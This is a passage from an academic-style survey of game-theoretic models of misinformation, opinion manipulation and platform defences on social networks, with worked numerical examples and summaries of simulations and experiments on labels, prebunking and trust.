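The equilibrium is also easy to compute, because it solves one linear equation per person. In the voting games, a lobby might use a few committed senators to force one stable vote out of many. An attacker here cannot choose among equilibria because there is only one, and so has to change the opinions, links or stubbornness that produce it.

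### Two measures of discord

*Polarisation* measures how far expressed opinions lie from their average *z̄*, and *disagreement* measures how far apart linked people are:

*P* = Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²  and  *D* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)², with one term for each link.

For the two users, *P* is 2/9 and *D* is 4/9. Polarisation can be high while disagreement in this sense is zero, as when two hostile camps never talk to each other.

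If links are mutual and everyone is equally stubborn, conversation brings opinions closer together without changing their average. An attacker who wants to move everyone in one direction should therefore push each person equally, and Gaitonde and colleagues show that the network's shape does not affect the result. The shape does matter a great deal when the attacker wants people to disagree with each other.

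### Sowing discord

US prosecutors accused Russia's Internet Research Agency of pursuing "a strategic goal to sow discord" around the 2016 election. Gaitonde and colleagues model an attacker with this aim. Everyone starts with an opinion of 0. The attacker plants new intrinsic opinions, perhaps with fake news or advertisements, and its budget limits the sum of the squares of these opinions. People then talk until their opinions reach equilibrium.

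Conversation reduces the differences in opinion that the attacker creates, but those differences count as disagreement only between users who talk to each other. Suppose the attacker gives two users intrinsic opinions of 1 and −1, and the link between them has strength *w*. In this version of the model, each person gives their own intrinsic opinion a weight of 1, and disagreement in equilibrium is 4*w*/(1 + 2*w*)². It is 0.28 for a weak link of 0.1, 0.50 for a link of 0.5, and 0.17 for a strong link of 5. A weak link leaves the users far apart but gives their difference little weight, while a strong link brings them close to agreement. In any network, disagreement is at most a quarter of the attacker's budget, which here is 2.

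In larger networks, the attacker's best plan depends on how much people listen to each other. If they listen little, the attacker should set each person against their immediate neighbours. If they listen a lot, conversation would erase those differences, so the attacker should plant opposite opinions on the two sides of a *sparse cut*, a division between two large groups with few links between them. The sparse cut is also best for an attacker who cares about all future elections, if the opinions people express at the end of one campaign become their intrinsic opinions in the next.

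For an attacker who maximises the sum of polarisation and disagreement, the result is the budget divided by 1 + λ₂. The number λ₂ is the second smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links, and it is small when a sparse cut exists. Applied to the nine people from the earlier sections, with a total link strength of 8 and a budget of 1, the formula gives:

| Network | λ₂ | Most discord the attacker can cause |
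|---|---|---|
| Nine people in a row | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Star | 1 | 0.50 |
| Every pair linked, at strength 2/9 | 2 | 0.33 |

For a given total link strength, the most robust network links every pair equally. The star is easy to destroy by removing its hub, but it resists discord better than the row because everyone's opinions mix through the hub.

These results assume that people disagree with the same people who shape their opinions. Gaitonde and colleagues also consider people who form opinions online and disagree with family or coworkers offline. If the two users above had an offline link of strength 1 but never talked online, they would keep the planted opinions of 1 and −1, and their disagreement would be 4 instead of 4/9. In general, the attacker gains a lot when some group is much better connected to outsiders in one network than in the other.

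### Insulating users

A defender can make some people harder to influence, for instance by teaching them to recognise fake accounts. In Gaitonde and colleagues' version, the defender moves first and gives each person a weight, and planting an opinion in someone with a higher weight uses more of the attacker's budget. The weights share a fixed limit, so protecting one person more means protecting others less. For many attacker goals the defender's problem is convex, meaning that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, and a computer can solve it efficiently.

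The best plan may leave the most connected person exposed. If the nine weights in the star must add up to nine, the attacker can cause discord of 0.50 when the weights are equal. The best weights are 0.2 for the hub and 1.1 for each leaf, which reduce the discord to about 0.45. An opinion planted in the hub moves everyone in the same direction. If the attacker plants 1 there, the hub says 0.2 and the leaves say 0.1. To cause discord, the attacker has to set leaves against one another. A defender who feared an attack on the average opinion would not want to expose the hub. The best weights also reduce discord by only 9 percent, so in this network insulation reduces discord less than the links already do.

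### Taking over accounts

Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, study an attacker who takes over a limited number of accounts and can set their intrinsic opinions anywhere between 0 and 1. They prove that the attacker should always choose 0 or 1. Taking over *k* accounts raises polarisation by at most 3*k*, and disagreement by at most 8*k* times the greatest total link strength of any user.

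Taking over two accounts can do more than twice as much damage as taking over one. If two linked users both start with opinion ½, setting one user's opinion to 0 produces a polarisation of 1/72, and also setting the other's to 1 raises it to 1/18, four times as much. An attacker who adds accounts greedily is therefore not guaranteed to come close to the best attack, unlike one who chooses channels greedily in the media games.

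The greedy attack still worked well in Chen and Rácz's simulations on a network of 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election. Taking over 20 accounts raised disagreement from 0.48 to 2.12 and polarisation from 0.29 to 2.34. These increases are large partly because the users nearly agreed to begin with. The polarisation figures mean that a typical expressed opinion, on a scale of 0 to 1, was about 0.02 from the average before the attack and about 0.07 after it.

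A simpler attack, which chose the users with the most average opinions and moved each to the more damaging extreme, was often nearly as effective as the greedy method. But on Twitter, choosing the extreme at random worked poorly, so the attacker needed some knowledge of the network. These results suggest that a platform should protect more than its most popular accounts, since a less popular user with average opinions can be a better target.

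### Moving the median

An election's outcome depends on which side the median voter takes, so an attacker may care more about the median opinion than about discord. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) studies an attacker who changes how stubborn people are but not their intrinsic opinions. The attacker recruits *stooges*, who either never compromise or repeat what they hear. The name comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors gave wrong answers to test whether others would go along.

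Suppose three voters are all linked and have intrinsic opinions 1, 0 and 0. Each voter's expressed opinion is half their intrinsic opinion plus half the average of the opinions the other two express. The expressed opinions are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so a candidate who wins only voters above 0.5 gets one vote of three and loses.

- If the first voter stops compromising, the three express 1, 0.33 and 0.33, and the candidate still loses.
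- If instead the second voter starts to follow the others completely, they express 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves the median exactly on the line.
- If both happen, they express 1, 0.71 and 0.43, and the candidate wins.

Two of the three voters still privately hold opinion 0, so the attack changes the result only if people vote in line with the opinions they express, which they need not do in a secret ballot.

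Finding the best stooges is NP-hard, and unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible median. A method that adds one stooge at a time can use up its budget shifting opinions that never cross the threshold needed to change the median. Ristache and colleagues replace the median with a smooth approximation, which lets a computer adjust everybody's stubbornness gradually.

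On networks of Twitter users discussing topics such as gun control and vaccines, a small percentage of stooges was often enough to flip the median. Ristache and colleagues attribute this partly to how skewed these networks are. In one network about protests in Baltimore, the median expressed opinion was 0.16 but the average was 0.45, so the losing side may already have been close to half. They set everyone's stubbornness to ½ and coded intrinsic opinions as 0 or 1 in most of the networks. A population with many moderate or very stubborn voters could behave differently.

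### A defender who expects new links

The network is fixed in the models so far, but on social media, posts can reach people who don't follow the poster. *Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (Li, Chen and Zhao, 2023) models this as a Stackelberg game. Opinions measure support for something harmful, and the defender wants the sum of expressed opinions to be low. The defender moves first, spending a budget on persuasion to lower people's intrinsic opinions. The attacker then picks a few users and pushes what they say to a limited number of others.

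Each new link gets a small weight *p*, and the target's existing links shrink to make room. Li and colleagues show that pushing user *u*'s opinion to user *v* changes the total by approximately

*p* × *r*ᵥ × (*z*ᵤ − *m*ᵥ),

where *m*ᵥ is the average opinion *v* currently hears and *r*ᵥ measures how much the total rises when *v* hears something more favourable. If *p* is 0.1, *r*ᵥ is 1.5, *z*ᵤ is 0.9 and *m*ᵥ is 0.2, the total rises by about 0.1. The attacker should therefore amplify the users who already express the most extreme support. The best targets are easily swayed, influence many others, and mostly hear the opposite view. The approximation makes the attack quick to compute, and the defender can find its own plan by repeatedly working out the best attack and adjusting to it.

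Li and colleagues tested this on 4,039 Facebook users. The attacker had six users to amplify, each of whom could reach 100 others, about 2.5 percent of the network. The attack raised the total opinion by 200 percent when the defender ignored the possibility of an attack, but only negligibly when the defender planned for one. Planning for an attack gave the defender a slightly worse result when none occurred.

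This is probably because a defender who ignores the attack concentrates on the most influential users and leaves some obscure ones with extreme opinions. The attacker then gives those users an audience. A platform that watches only prominent accounts could make the same mistake.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The 200 percent is relative to the low total that the defender had already achieved with a budget of 2,000, which was enough to move every user by half of the scale. The persuasion experiments in the previous section produced far smaller shifts. Li and colleagues also drew the Facebook users' opinions, their stubbornness and the strength of their links at random.

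### Fast messages and slow opinions

A campaign lasts for weeks, and each side can react to the other's messages. In *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (Bayiz, Amini and colleagues, 2025), an attacker and a defender play repeated rounds. Opinions are points on a plane instead of a line, and people talk mostly to others with similar opinions. The attacker wants to pull opinions towards a target, and the defender wants them to stay where they started. Each round has four steps:

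1. The attacker chooses a message, which is also a point on the plane. The defender sees it and chooses a reply.
2. Each message reaches people whose opinions are close to it, and they pass it on. Sharing is fast, so it finishes before anybody's opinion changes.
3. Each person adds up what they heard. The defender's message counts as +1 and the attacker's as −1, so equal amounts cancel out.
4. People move towards the messages, mostly towards the side they heard more from. The more one side dominates, the further they move. They are also pulled back towards their starting opinions.

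Step 3 may make the defender's job easier than it is in reality. If a person hears equally from both sides, their opinion doesn't change, so the defender only needs to match the attacker's reach, however persuasive the attacker's message is.

Exact equilibria are infeasible to compute for thousands of people, so Bayiz and colleagues group people into clusters that split and merge as opinions change. The model also limits how deeply the players reason. Each player starts by assuming that the other will repeat its last message, works out a reply, then considers the other's reply to that, and so on for up to ten levels. The players plan a few rounds ahead and revise their plans when they see what happened. Ten levels is a lot for a human strategist, and the experiments on group agreement described later are a better guide to how people reason.

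Bayiz and colleagues simulated a synthetic network of 3,000 people and a Facebook network of 4,038. In both, the attacker concentrated on clusters near its target and pulled part of the network away, while the defender held the rest. In the synthetic network, the attacker cared about only one of the two dimensions of opinion. It used the other to match its messages to a dense cluster, much as a campaigner might win people over with a shared hobby before raising politics. The defender was at a disadvantage because Bayiz and colleagues penalized its extreme messages four times as heavily as the attacker's.

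They then varied how similar people had to be to talk to one another. If people talked only to those very similar to them, messages did not travel far and the attacker did badly. The attacker also did badly if everybody talked to everybody, because both messages reached the same people and cancelled out. The attacker did best between these extremes, where most real social networks probably lie. A platform that tries to break up closed communities could therefore help the attacker by moving the network from the first extreme towards the middle.

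This result matches Gaitonde and colleagues' finding that a fully linked network is robust, but the two models differ on divided networks. Gaitonde and colleagues' attacker can plant an opinion in anyone directly, so a divided network helps it. Bayiz and colleagues' attacker depends on people to pass its messages on, which they cannot do in a very divided network. Which result applies depends on whether the attacker can buy access to each community or has to rely on sharing.

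### When many people exaggerate

Users may also manipulate one another. Someone who holds a moderate view on immigration may argue for a more extreme one, expecting the conversation to end somewhere in between. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2025) allows any group of users to do this, each with their own aims. Before the conversation, each manipulator privately chooses a false intrinsic opinion, or *claim*. The conversation then runs as if the claims were true, but each person's cost still depends on their true opinion.

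The two users with opinions 1 and −1 show what happens. If they claim *a* and *b*, the conversation settles at expressed opinions of (2*a* + *b*)/3 and (*a* + 2*b*)/3, which are (*a* − *b*)/3 apart. The first user's cost is therefore

½((*a* − *b*)/3)² + ½((2*a* + *b*)/3 − 1)².

To find the best claim, set the derivative with respect to *a* to zero:

(*a* − *b*)/9 + (2/3)((2*a* + *b*)/3 − 1) = 0, which simplifies to 5*a* + *b* = 6.

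The same calculation for the second user gives *a* + 5*b* = −6. The solution is *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1.5. The users express ½ and −½, so they are 1 apart, and each is ½ away from their true opinion. Each pays ½(1)² + ½(½)² = 5/8, and the total is 5/4. Compared with the honest total of 8/9, the cost has risen by a factor of 45/32, or about 1.41. (The formulas that Jalan and Papachristou print for this example contain two sign errors, but their cost function gives these figures.)

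Polarisation and disagreement both rise by a factor of 9/4. Neither user wants this, but each has a reason to exaggerate whatever the other does:

| Cost to a user who | if the other is honest | if the other exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| is honest | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| claims 1.5 times their true opinion | 0.40 | 0.63 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing two neighbouring sites that would both be safer if both bought protection. It gets worse when the users care more about each other, because people who listen closely are easier to sway by exaggerating. If the link has a strength of 10, each claims about 7.5 times their true opinion, and the total cost is 5.5 times what it would be if they were honest.

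For larger groups, the equilibrium is the solution to a set of linear equations, one for each manipulator, and nobody randomises. A lone manipulator's best claim is a multiple of their true opinion plus a correction that counteracts the others' opinions.

Jalan and Papachristou call the ratio of total cost with manipulation to total cost without it the *price of misreporting*. It is similar to the price of anarchy, but compares manipulation with the ordinary equilibrium instead of the best possible outcome. They give an upper limit for the case in which everyone manipulates and is equally stubborn. This limit rises steeply with the number of links held by the most connected user. In the two-user example it is 54, while the actual ratio is 1.41, and it exceeds a million if somebody has 100 links and everyone's stubbornness is ½. The proof uses a formula that gives claims of 2 instead of 1.5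 in the two-user example, so the limit needs a new proof before anyone relies on it.

### Twitter, Reddit and political blogs

Jalan and Papachristou simulated manipulation on three networks: the 548 Twitter users, 556 Reddit users who posted about politics, and 1,490 American political blogs. In one test, the more central half of the users manipulated. The table shows how much of the variation in these users' expressed opinions under manipulation could be predicted from what they would have said if everyone were honest (the *R*² of a linear regression):

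| Network | Stubbornness ¼ | Stubbornness ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Political blogs | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Twitter | below 0.25 | below 0.25 |

On Reddit, manipulation mostly preserved the pattern of opinions. On Twitter, readers would have learned little from the posts about what these users really thought. For the blogs, the effect depended on the level of stubbornness the researchers chose. Liberal blogs changed more than conservative ones.

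A few manipulators could have a large effect. When the most central 1 percent manipulated, which is about five people in the Twitter network, Jalan and Papachristou report changes of several orders of magnitude. Chen and Rácz's attacker took control of 20 accounts in the same network and raised polarisation only eightfold. One likely reason is that Chen and Rácz keep opinions between 0 and 1, whereas Jalan and Papachristou let people claim any number. Real people cannot exaggerate without limit, because others eventually stop believing them.

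More manipulators did not always make things worse. Disagreement sometimes fell as their number grew, because they pulled in opposite directions.

### Detecting exaggeration

A platform that knows the links and everyone's stubbornness can calculate what people claim from the opinions they express. In the two-user example, a user's claim equals their expressed opinion plus the gap between them and the other user. The first user expresses ½ and the gap is 1, so their claim is 1.5.

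Jalan and Papachristou propose comparing the average of these claims with a historical average, using a *t*-test. In their simulations, the test rarely raised a false alarm or missed manipulation. But because it compares only averages, it would miss the two users, whose claims of 1.5 and −1.5 average zero, as do their true opinions. The model was built to study opposing manipulators, so a test of how widely the claims vary would suit it better.

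Another method tries to identify the manipulators. It predicts each user's intrinsic opinion from other information, such as a numerical summary of their activity, using a form of regression that a few false values cannot distort. It then flags the users whose claimed opinions are furthest from the predictions. This works only if manipulators are a small share of users, and the platform has to specify how many there are.

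Both methods depend on the platform's estimate of users' stubbornness. If the two users are honest and their stubbornness is ½, but the platform believes it is ¼, the platform would calculate claims of 2.33 and −2.33 instead of 1 and −1, and might accuse them of exaggerating. The simulations do not test for this error, because the manipulators behave exactly as the model assumes.

### What has been measured on real people

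The studies take some of their numbers from real data and choose the rest:

| Quantity | Measured or inferred from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is linked to whom | Twitter interactions, Facebook friendships, links between blogs | Synthetic networks |
| Opinions | Twitter and Reddit posts, scored by software; blogs labelled liberal or conservative | Facebook, in both studies |
| Stubbornness | – | ¼, ½ or random |
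| Strength of links | – | Usually equal or random |
| Budgets and costs of attacker and defender | – | All studies |

Even the measured quantities fit the models imperfectly. Two Reddit users count as linked if they both posted in at least two of the same other forums, whether or not they read each other's posts. The scores for Twitter and Reddit posts measure expressed opinions but are used as intrinsic ones. If users had already influenced each other before posting, the simulation applies that influence twice and probably makes people look more alike than they are.

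Li and colleagues and Bayiz and colleagues both used Facebook friendship data from the same source, but neither had data on the users' opinions. Li and colleagues drew opinions at random between 0.6 and 1. Bayiz and colleagues used the positions that a network-drawing algorithm gave to users. The algorithm places friends close together, so friends in their study have similar opinions by construction.

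The Friedkin-Johnsen model has better support. Ristache and colleagues cite a paper by Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo, who write that it is the only model of its kind to have been tested in a sustained series of experiments on people. Those experiments used small and medium-sized groups in which everyone could hear everyone else, with no hidden attacker. They are evidence that people average opinions roughly as the model assumes, but they do not provide stubbornness values for thousands of strangers on a platform. Those values matter a lot, since raising stubbornness from ¼ to ½ in the blog study increased *R*² from 0.18 to 0.74.

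## Users as players: sharing, checking and trusting

In the media-channel game, a user who receives a false story switches with a fixed probability. In most of the opinion models, users average what they hear with what they already think. Neither kind of user reacts to the defence, so if a platform starts removing false stories, they are no quicker to believe the ones that remain. Real users might believe those stories more readily, and an attacker or a platform could exploit this. Economists have therefore built games in which each user has options and payoffs, as the attacker and defender do.

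### When a doubtful story is worth sharing

The following is a simplified example with invented payoffs. A user receives a story that is true with probability *p*. Ignoring it is worth 0, and sharing a true story gains 1 in friends' appreciation. If the story is false, friends expose it with probability *e*, which costs the user 3 in embarrassment. A false story that nobody exposes costs the user nothing. Sharing is then worth *p* − 3*e*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when

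*p* > 3*e*/(1 + 3*e*).

If friends expose half of all falsehoods, the user shares a story when its chance of being true is above 0.6. If like-minded friends expose only one in ten, the threshold falls to about 0.23, so the same user will share some stories that are probably false.

Now suppose the user can also check the story, at a cost of 0.2, and share it only if it is true. Checking is worth *p* − 0.2, so the best choice is:

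| Chance that the story is true | Friends expose half of falsehoods | Friends expose one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Ignore | Ignore |
| 0.2 to 0.33 | Check | Check |
| 0.33 to 0.87 | Check | Share unchecked |
| Above 0.87 | Share unchecked | Share unchecked |

The exposure rate depends on the friends' choices. If they often check stories, a careless user is likely to get caught, which is a reason to check too. But a story is more likely to be true if the people who passed it on checked it, so the user has less reason to check.

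*Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2021) analyses a game in which both effects appear. Each user who shares a story passes it to one other until, at a random moment, it goes viral and each sharer reaches several. Before then, the audience is too small to make checking worthwhile, so users who agree with the story share it and the rest ignore it. Once it is viral, users who disagree check it, partly because exposing a well-known falsehood brings them credit. Everyone who shared the story unchecked incurs a penalty if it turns out to be false.

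In this game, *homophily*, the tendency of like-minded people to be linked, can either reduce or increase misinformation. When homophily is weak, a small increase reduces misinformation. A sceptic who shares the story becomes more likely to reach other sceptics, who would expose it, and so has more reason to check first. That in turn makes the story's supporters more careful. When homophily is strong, supporters rarely meet a sceptic, and a further increase helps false stories spread. *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020) shows a related result: homophily favours rumours over the truth when users check only the messages they are biased against. In an example where users also check messages that fit their bias, homophily makes no difference.

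### A platform that wants engagement

The social network in these games depends partly on what a platform decides to show people. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, make the platform a player and replace checking with public disapproval. Each article has a left-wing or right-wing message and a known reliability, which determines the probability *φ* that it is true. Each user has a prior belief *b* that the right-wing side is correct. A user who receives the article can:

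- **ignore** it, for a payoff of 0;
- **dislike** it, for a gain if it is false, minus a fixed cost for the effort;
- **share** it, for a gain if it is true or a loss if it is false, plus a gain for each neighbour who shares it again and a loss for each who dislikes it.

A true article supports the correct side with probability *p*, which is above ½, and a false one does so with probability *q*, which is at most ½. By Bayes' rule, a user who sees a right-wing article believes it to be true with probability

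*π* = *φA* / (*φA* + (1 − *φ*)*B*),

where *A* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) and *B* = *qb* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*). *A* is how likely the user thinks a true article is to be right-wing, and *B* is the same for a false one. The more right-wing the user, the more believable the article. In every equilibrium, users therefore follow two cutoffs: those who agree most share the article, those who disagree most dislike it, and those in between ignore it.

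One of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples shows how the platform uses this. Half of the *N* users are left-wing (*b* = ¼) and half are right-wing (*b* = ¾). A third of articles are true. True articles always support the correct side, and false ones support either side at random. A right-wing user gives a right-wing article a 43 percent chance of being true, and a left-wing user gives it 20 percent. The payoff from sharing is 2*π* − 1, plus 1/(2*N*) for each neighbour who shares the article and minus 1/(2*N*) for each who dislikes it.

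If everyone is linked, the left-wing users dislike the article. Even if all the right-wing users shared it, the shares and dislikes would cancel out and each right-wing user would get 2 × 0.43 − 1 = −0.14, so they don't share it. If the platform shows the article only to right-wing users, there are no dislikes, and each user who shares it gets −0.14 + 0.25 = 0.11. Half the population then shares an article that they think is probably false. If four fifths of articles were true, left-wing users would want to share it too, and the platform would do best by linking everybody.

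The general result has the same form. The platform chooses who sees each article to maximise the share of users who pass it on. The platform's best network splits users into two unconnected groups if the article's reliability is below some threshold, and links everyone if it is above. Separating users removes the objections that would discourage sharing, but also limits how far an article can spread, and the first effect matters more for unreliable articles. The threshold rises when users are more polarised or the topic is more divisive.

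This result depends on which equilibrium users reach. In the example, a right-wing user who expects nobody else to share the article has an expected payoff of −0.14 from sharing it, so nobody sharing is also an equilibrium. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the equilibrium with the most sharing, which is the best case for the platform. They also assume that users reason perfectly and know how the algorithm works.

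These models also make assumptions about the platform's goal. *Fake News Propagation and Detection* (Papanastasiou, 2020) studies a platform that watches users share an article one after another and decides when to fact-check it. In the 2021 version of Acemoglu and colleagues' game, a platform that only wants engagement still checks articles and marks them as verified when its sources are fairly moderate, because users share verified articles freely. It leaves extreme articles unchecked and shows them to users who agree with them.

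*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's algorithm, objects that such models treat the algorithm as an abstract policy. They therefore cannot show which part of a real recommendation system spreads misinformation or what the platform should change.

In the model, unreliable articles also spread less than reliable ones, other things being equal, but a study of Twitter found that false news travelled further and faster than true news. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that many unreliable articles are sensational, so sharing them brings more social rewards. They cite another study in which false stories no longer spread further once the researchers accounted for sensationalism.

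### How a partial defence can backfire

In the simplified example without the option to check, a user sees 100 posts, half of them false, and cannot tell which. Friends expose half of all falsehoods, so the threshold for sharing is 0.6, and the user shares nothing. The platform then labels 25 of the 50 false posts. Of the 75 posts without a label, two thirds are true, which is above the threshold. The user now shares all 75, including 25 false ones. People take the absence of a warning as a sign that a post is accurate, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*.

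The platform may respond as well. In the example with left-wing and right-wing users, suppose a regulator removes 40 percent of false articles before anybody sees them. The remaining articles are now true 45 percent of the time instead of 33. That is enough for left-wing users to share a right-wing article if everybody else does, so the platform links the two groups. A false article used to reach half of the users. It now has a 60 percent chance of reaching all of them, so its average audience rises from 50 to 60 percent of users. Removing a few false articles would have helped, because the platform would have kept the groups apart, and so would removing more than half. Acemoglu and colleagues put the harmful range at 25 to 50 percent. (With the payoffs they give for disliking an article, it starts at 35 percent. They also describe the article as equally likely to be true or false, but their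 figures require a one-in-three chance that it is true.)

They find similar problems with other rules:

- **Showing where an article comes from.** This lets each user spot a falsehood with some probability. If that probability is high, it works better than removing the same share of false articles, because many users check independently. If it is low, users may trust an article merely because others have already seen it. In one example, each user detects 3 in 16 falsehoods, and the platform sends the article through two people before showing it to everyone else. False articles then reach and convince about 54 percent of users, compared with 50 percent without the rule.
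- **Limits on the share of misinformation.** A strict limit can make a platform give up on complying. If compliance would cost it 10 in lost engagement, and a fine of 30 follows one violation in four, breaking the rule costs only 7.5 on average.
- **Limits on separating users by ideology.** These reduce the spread of unreliable articles because people who disagree get to see them and object. In the opinion game of Bayiz and colleagues, breaking up closed communities could help the attacker, but users there had no way to object to a message.

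The people who write false stories can react too. *Misinformation in Social Media* (Cisternas and Vásquez, 2022) models producers who earn money from views and users who decide whether to check a story, share it unchecked or not share it. Users dislike having shared a falsehood even if nobody finds out, and some mind more than others. Suppose a user gains 1 from sharing a true story and loses 0.2 by checking. When a quarter of stories are false, users share unchecked if they would lose less than 0.8 by sharing a false one. If an automatic filter cuts the proportion of false stories to a tenth, that limit rises to 2, so fewer users check. In an equilibrium where many users check, the filter still helps them, because they share more without checking only while false stories stay rare.

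When stories are easier to check, users may check less and more stories may be false. The game can have several equilibria, and in one of them some users are indifferent between checking a story and ignoring it. If checking costs 0.4, this requires 60 percent of stories to be false, so that the 40 percent chance of finding a true one just covers the cost. If the cost falls to 0.3, 70 percent must be false, and users check less. This compares two equilibria and doesn't show that users would move from one to the other. In the equilibrium where many users check, a lower cost leads to more checking and fewer false stories. Labelling true stories also has a drawback, because a larger share of the stories without a label is then false.

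### Experiments on labels

Experiments support both the benefit of labels and their side effect. *Belief in False Information* (2026) reports that warning labels reduce belief in the posts that carry them but may make people more likely to believe unlabelled posts. Cisternas and Vásquez cite a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which labelling only some false headlines made participants rate the others as more accurate and share them more.

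Labels may also do little outside the laboratory. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, describes research on Twitter in which warning labels had no overall effect on how users interacted with posts, though labels that explained the problem well could reduce interaction. Some interventions also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

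In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several measures in a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. They reminded some users that false news was circulating, offered others a fact-check, asked others for an extra click before sharing, and prompted others to consider the content carefully. The reminder worked best. Users who received it shared fewer false posts and more true ones.

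They then fitted a model of sharing to the results to find out why the measures worked. All of them, including the fact-check, worked by making users think about their reputation or by making sharing take more effort. Changes in whether users believed the posts played a negligible role. In the simplified example, thinking more about reputation is like raising the loss from being caught from 3 to 4, which raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.67. But a higher loss alone would also reduce the sharing of true posts, so reminding people of their reputation presumably also makes them value sharing true posts more.

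This result seems to conflict with the implied truth effect. If beliefs about accuracy hardly affect sharing, people should not share unlabelled posts much more when those posts seem more accurate, but in the 2020 experiment they did. However, the two studies tested different measures, and Guriev and colleagues' conclusion depends on their model of why people share.

Those reasons matter for the defence. Sisak and Denter (2024), in *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties*, compare users who want to seem competent with users who want to display their political views. Competent users can check a story for free, and the others can't check at all. Either motive can make false stories spread more than true ones, but in different circumstances:

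- Users who want to seem competent share surprising stories, because news that everybody expects says little about the person who shares it. False stories do well if they are mostly surprising to the audience.
- Among users who want to display their views, only those with strong opinions share. False stories do well if they mostly confirm what the audience already believes.

Reminding users about accuracy pushes them from the second motive towards the first. This may help when false stories confirm the audience's views, but it can lower the quality of what people share when false stories are mostly surprising.

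### Advance warnings

A defender can also warn people before they meet a false story. Psychologists call this *prebunking* or *inoculation*, because it exposes people to a weakened version of a false claim and the arguments against it. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested it on 4,293 registered US voters before the 2024 election. They assigned each participant one of five election myths, such as the claim that hackers change results. Participants first read an AI-written article. For half of them, it was a prebunking article based on official information about election security, and for the other half it was about return-to-office policies. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting their assigned myth.

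| Average rating from 0 to 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the myth, with warning | 4.85 | 4.78 |
| Belief in the myth, without warning | 4.89 | 5.32 |
| Confidence in the national vote count, with warning | 6.69 | 6.52 |
| Confidence in the national vote count, without warning | 6.62 | 6.25 |

The warning reduced belief in the myth by about half a point compared with no warning. Most of this reduction came from cancelling out the persuasive article, since belief in the myth hardly fell among those who had read the warning. A week later, the effect on belief was smaller but still statistically significant, while the effect on confidence in the vote count, about 0.19 points, was no longer significant. The warnings worked about equally well for supporters of both parties. Human review of the AI's articles made no detectable difference, so a defender could produce them quickly.

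Like many of the persuasion experiments described earlier, Linegar and colleagues' experiment did not examine how messages reach readers, and it measured beliefs rather than sharing. Outside an experiment, the false story may come weeks after the warning. In a sharing game, a warning could protect people who never read it, because their friends would be better at recognising the falsehood. If warnings raised like-minded friends' chance of exposing a falsehood from 10 to 30 percent, the sharing threshold would rise from 0.23 to 0.47 for everyone in the group.

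### Whom people trust

Sharing games treat one story at a time. Over a longer period, people also learn from what their friends believe, and an attacker can use this by feeding false messages to only some of them. *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2021) studies an attacker who pays a fixed cost for each person it targets. Targets can't tell its messages from ordinary news, and a target who relied only on this mix of news would end up certain of the falsehood. Most people's beliefs are a weighted average of what their own news suggests and what their neighbours believe. A few people know the truth and never change their minds.

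Suppose people act on the falsehood once they think it more likely than not, and the attacker targets everyone who doesn't already know the truth. In a ring where each person gives equal weight to their own news and to one neighbour, the person next to an informed one gives the falsehood a probability of ½, the next person ¾, and the next ⅞. Each informed person therefore protects only the person next to them, so a larger ring needs more informed people, evenly spaced. In a network where everybody listens to everybody, two informed people keep the probability at ⅓ for everyone else, whatever the size of the population.

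That second result depends on an assumption about weights. People in the fully linked network count their own news as only one opinion among many, so in a large population they almost ignore it. If 1,000 people, two of them informed, each gave half of the weight to their own news and split the rest equally among everyone, the others would still think the falsehood 99.8 percent likely to be true. Dense links therefore protect people only if they trust one another more than their news.

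Populations can be most vulnerable to an attacker when people give moderate weight to their own news. If they give it very little weight, the informed few eventually convince everyone. If they rely on it almost entirely, the attacker has to pay to reach each person directly, which may cost too much. In between, the attacker can target some people and let them influence the rest.

Scepticism can therefore backfire. In an extension of the model, people who suspect manipulation give less weight to their news and more to their neighbours, which can move a self-reliant population into the vulnerable middle. But if messages cost the attacker almost nothing, as they often do online, more scepticism about the news always makes people's beliefs more accurate.

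Mostagir and colleagues also let people choose how much to rely on their own news. Each person does best by choosing roughly the same level of reliance as the others. Someone who trusts neighbours while the neighbours trust manipulated news will pick up the falsehood from them. Someone who trusts the news while everybody else listens to the informed few misses out on what those few know. A population can therefore settle at an intermediate level of reliance that leaves it vulnerable to manipulation, even though everyone would be better off if they all chose a different level.

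### What the defender should maximise

In the zero-sum games, the defender only had to minimise the attacker's gain. Once users have goals of their own, the best defence depends on whose goals count. The 100 posts from the simplified example, half of them false, show how far the answers can differ:

| | True posts shared | False posts shared | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed friends, no labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
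| Mixed friends, half of the false posts labelled | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Like-minded friends, no labels | 50 | 50 | 35 |

A defender who only wants to stop falsehoods should not label any posts, because the user then shares nothing. A defender who counts each true post shared as a gain and each false one as an equal loss should label posts. A platform that wants engagement prefers users to have like-minded friends, and so do the users, because they are rarely caught sharing falsehoods among such friends. The user's payoff leaves out the harm to friends who believe the false posts, so giving users what they want does not necessarily keep them well informed.

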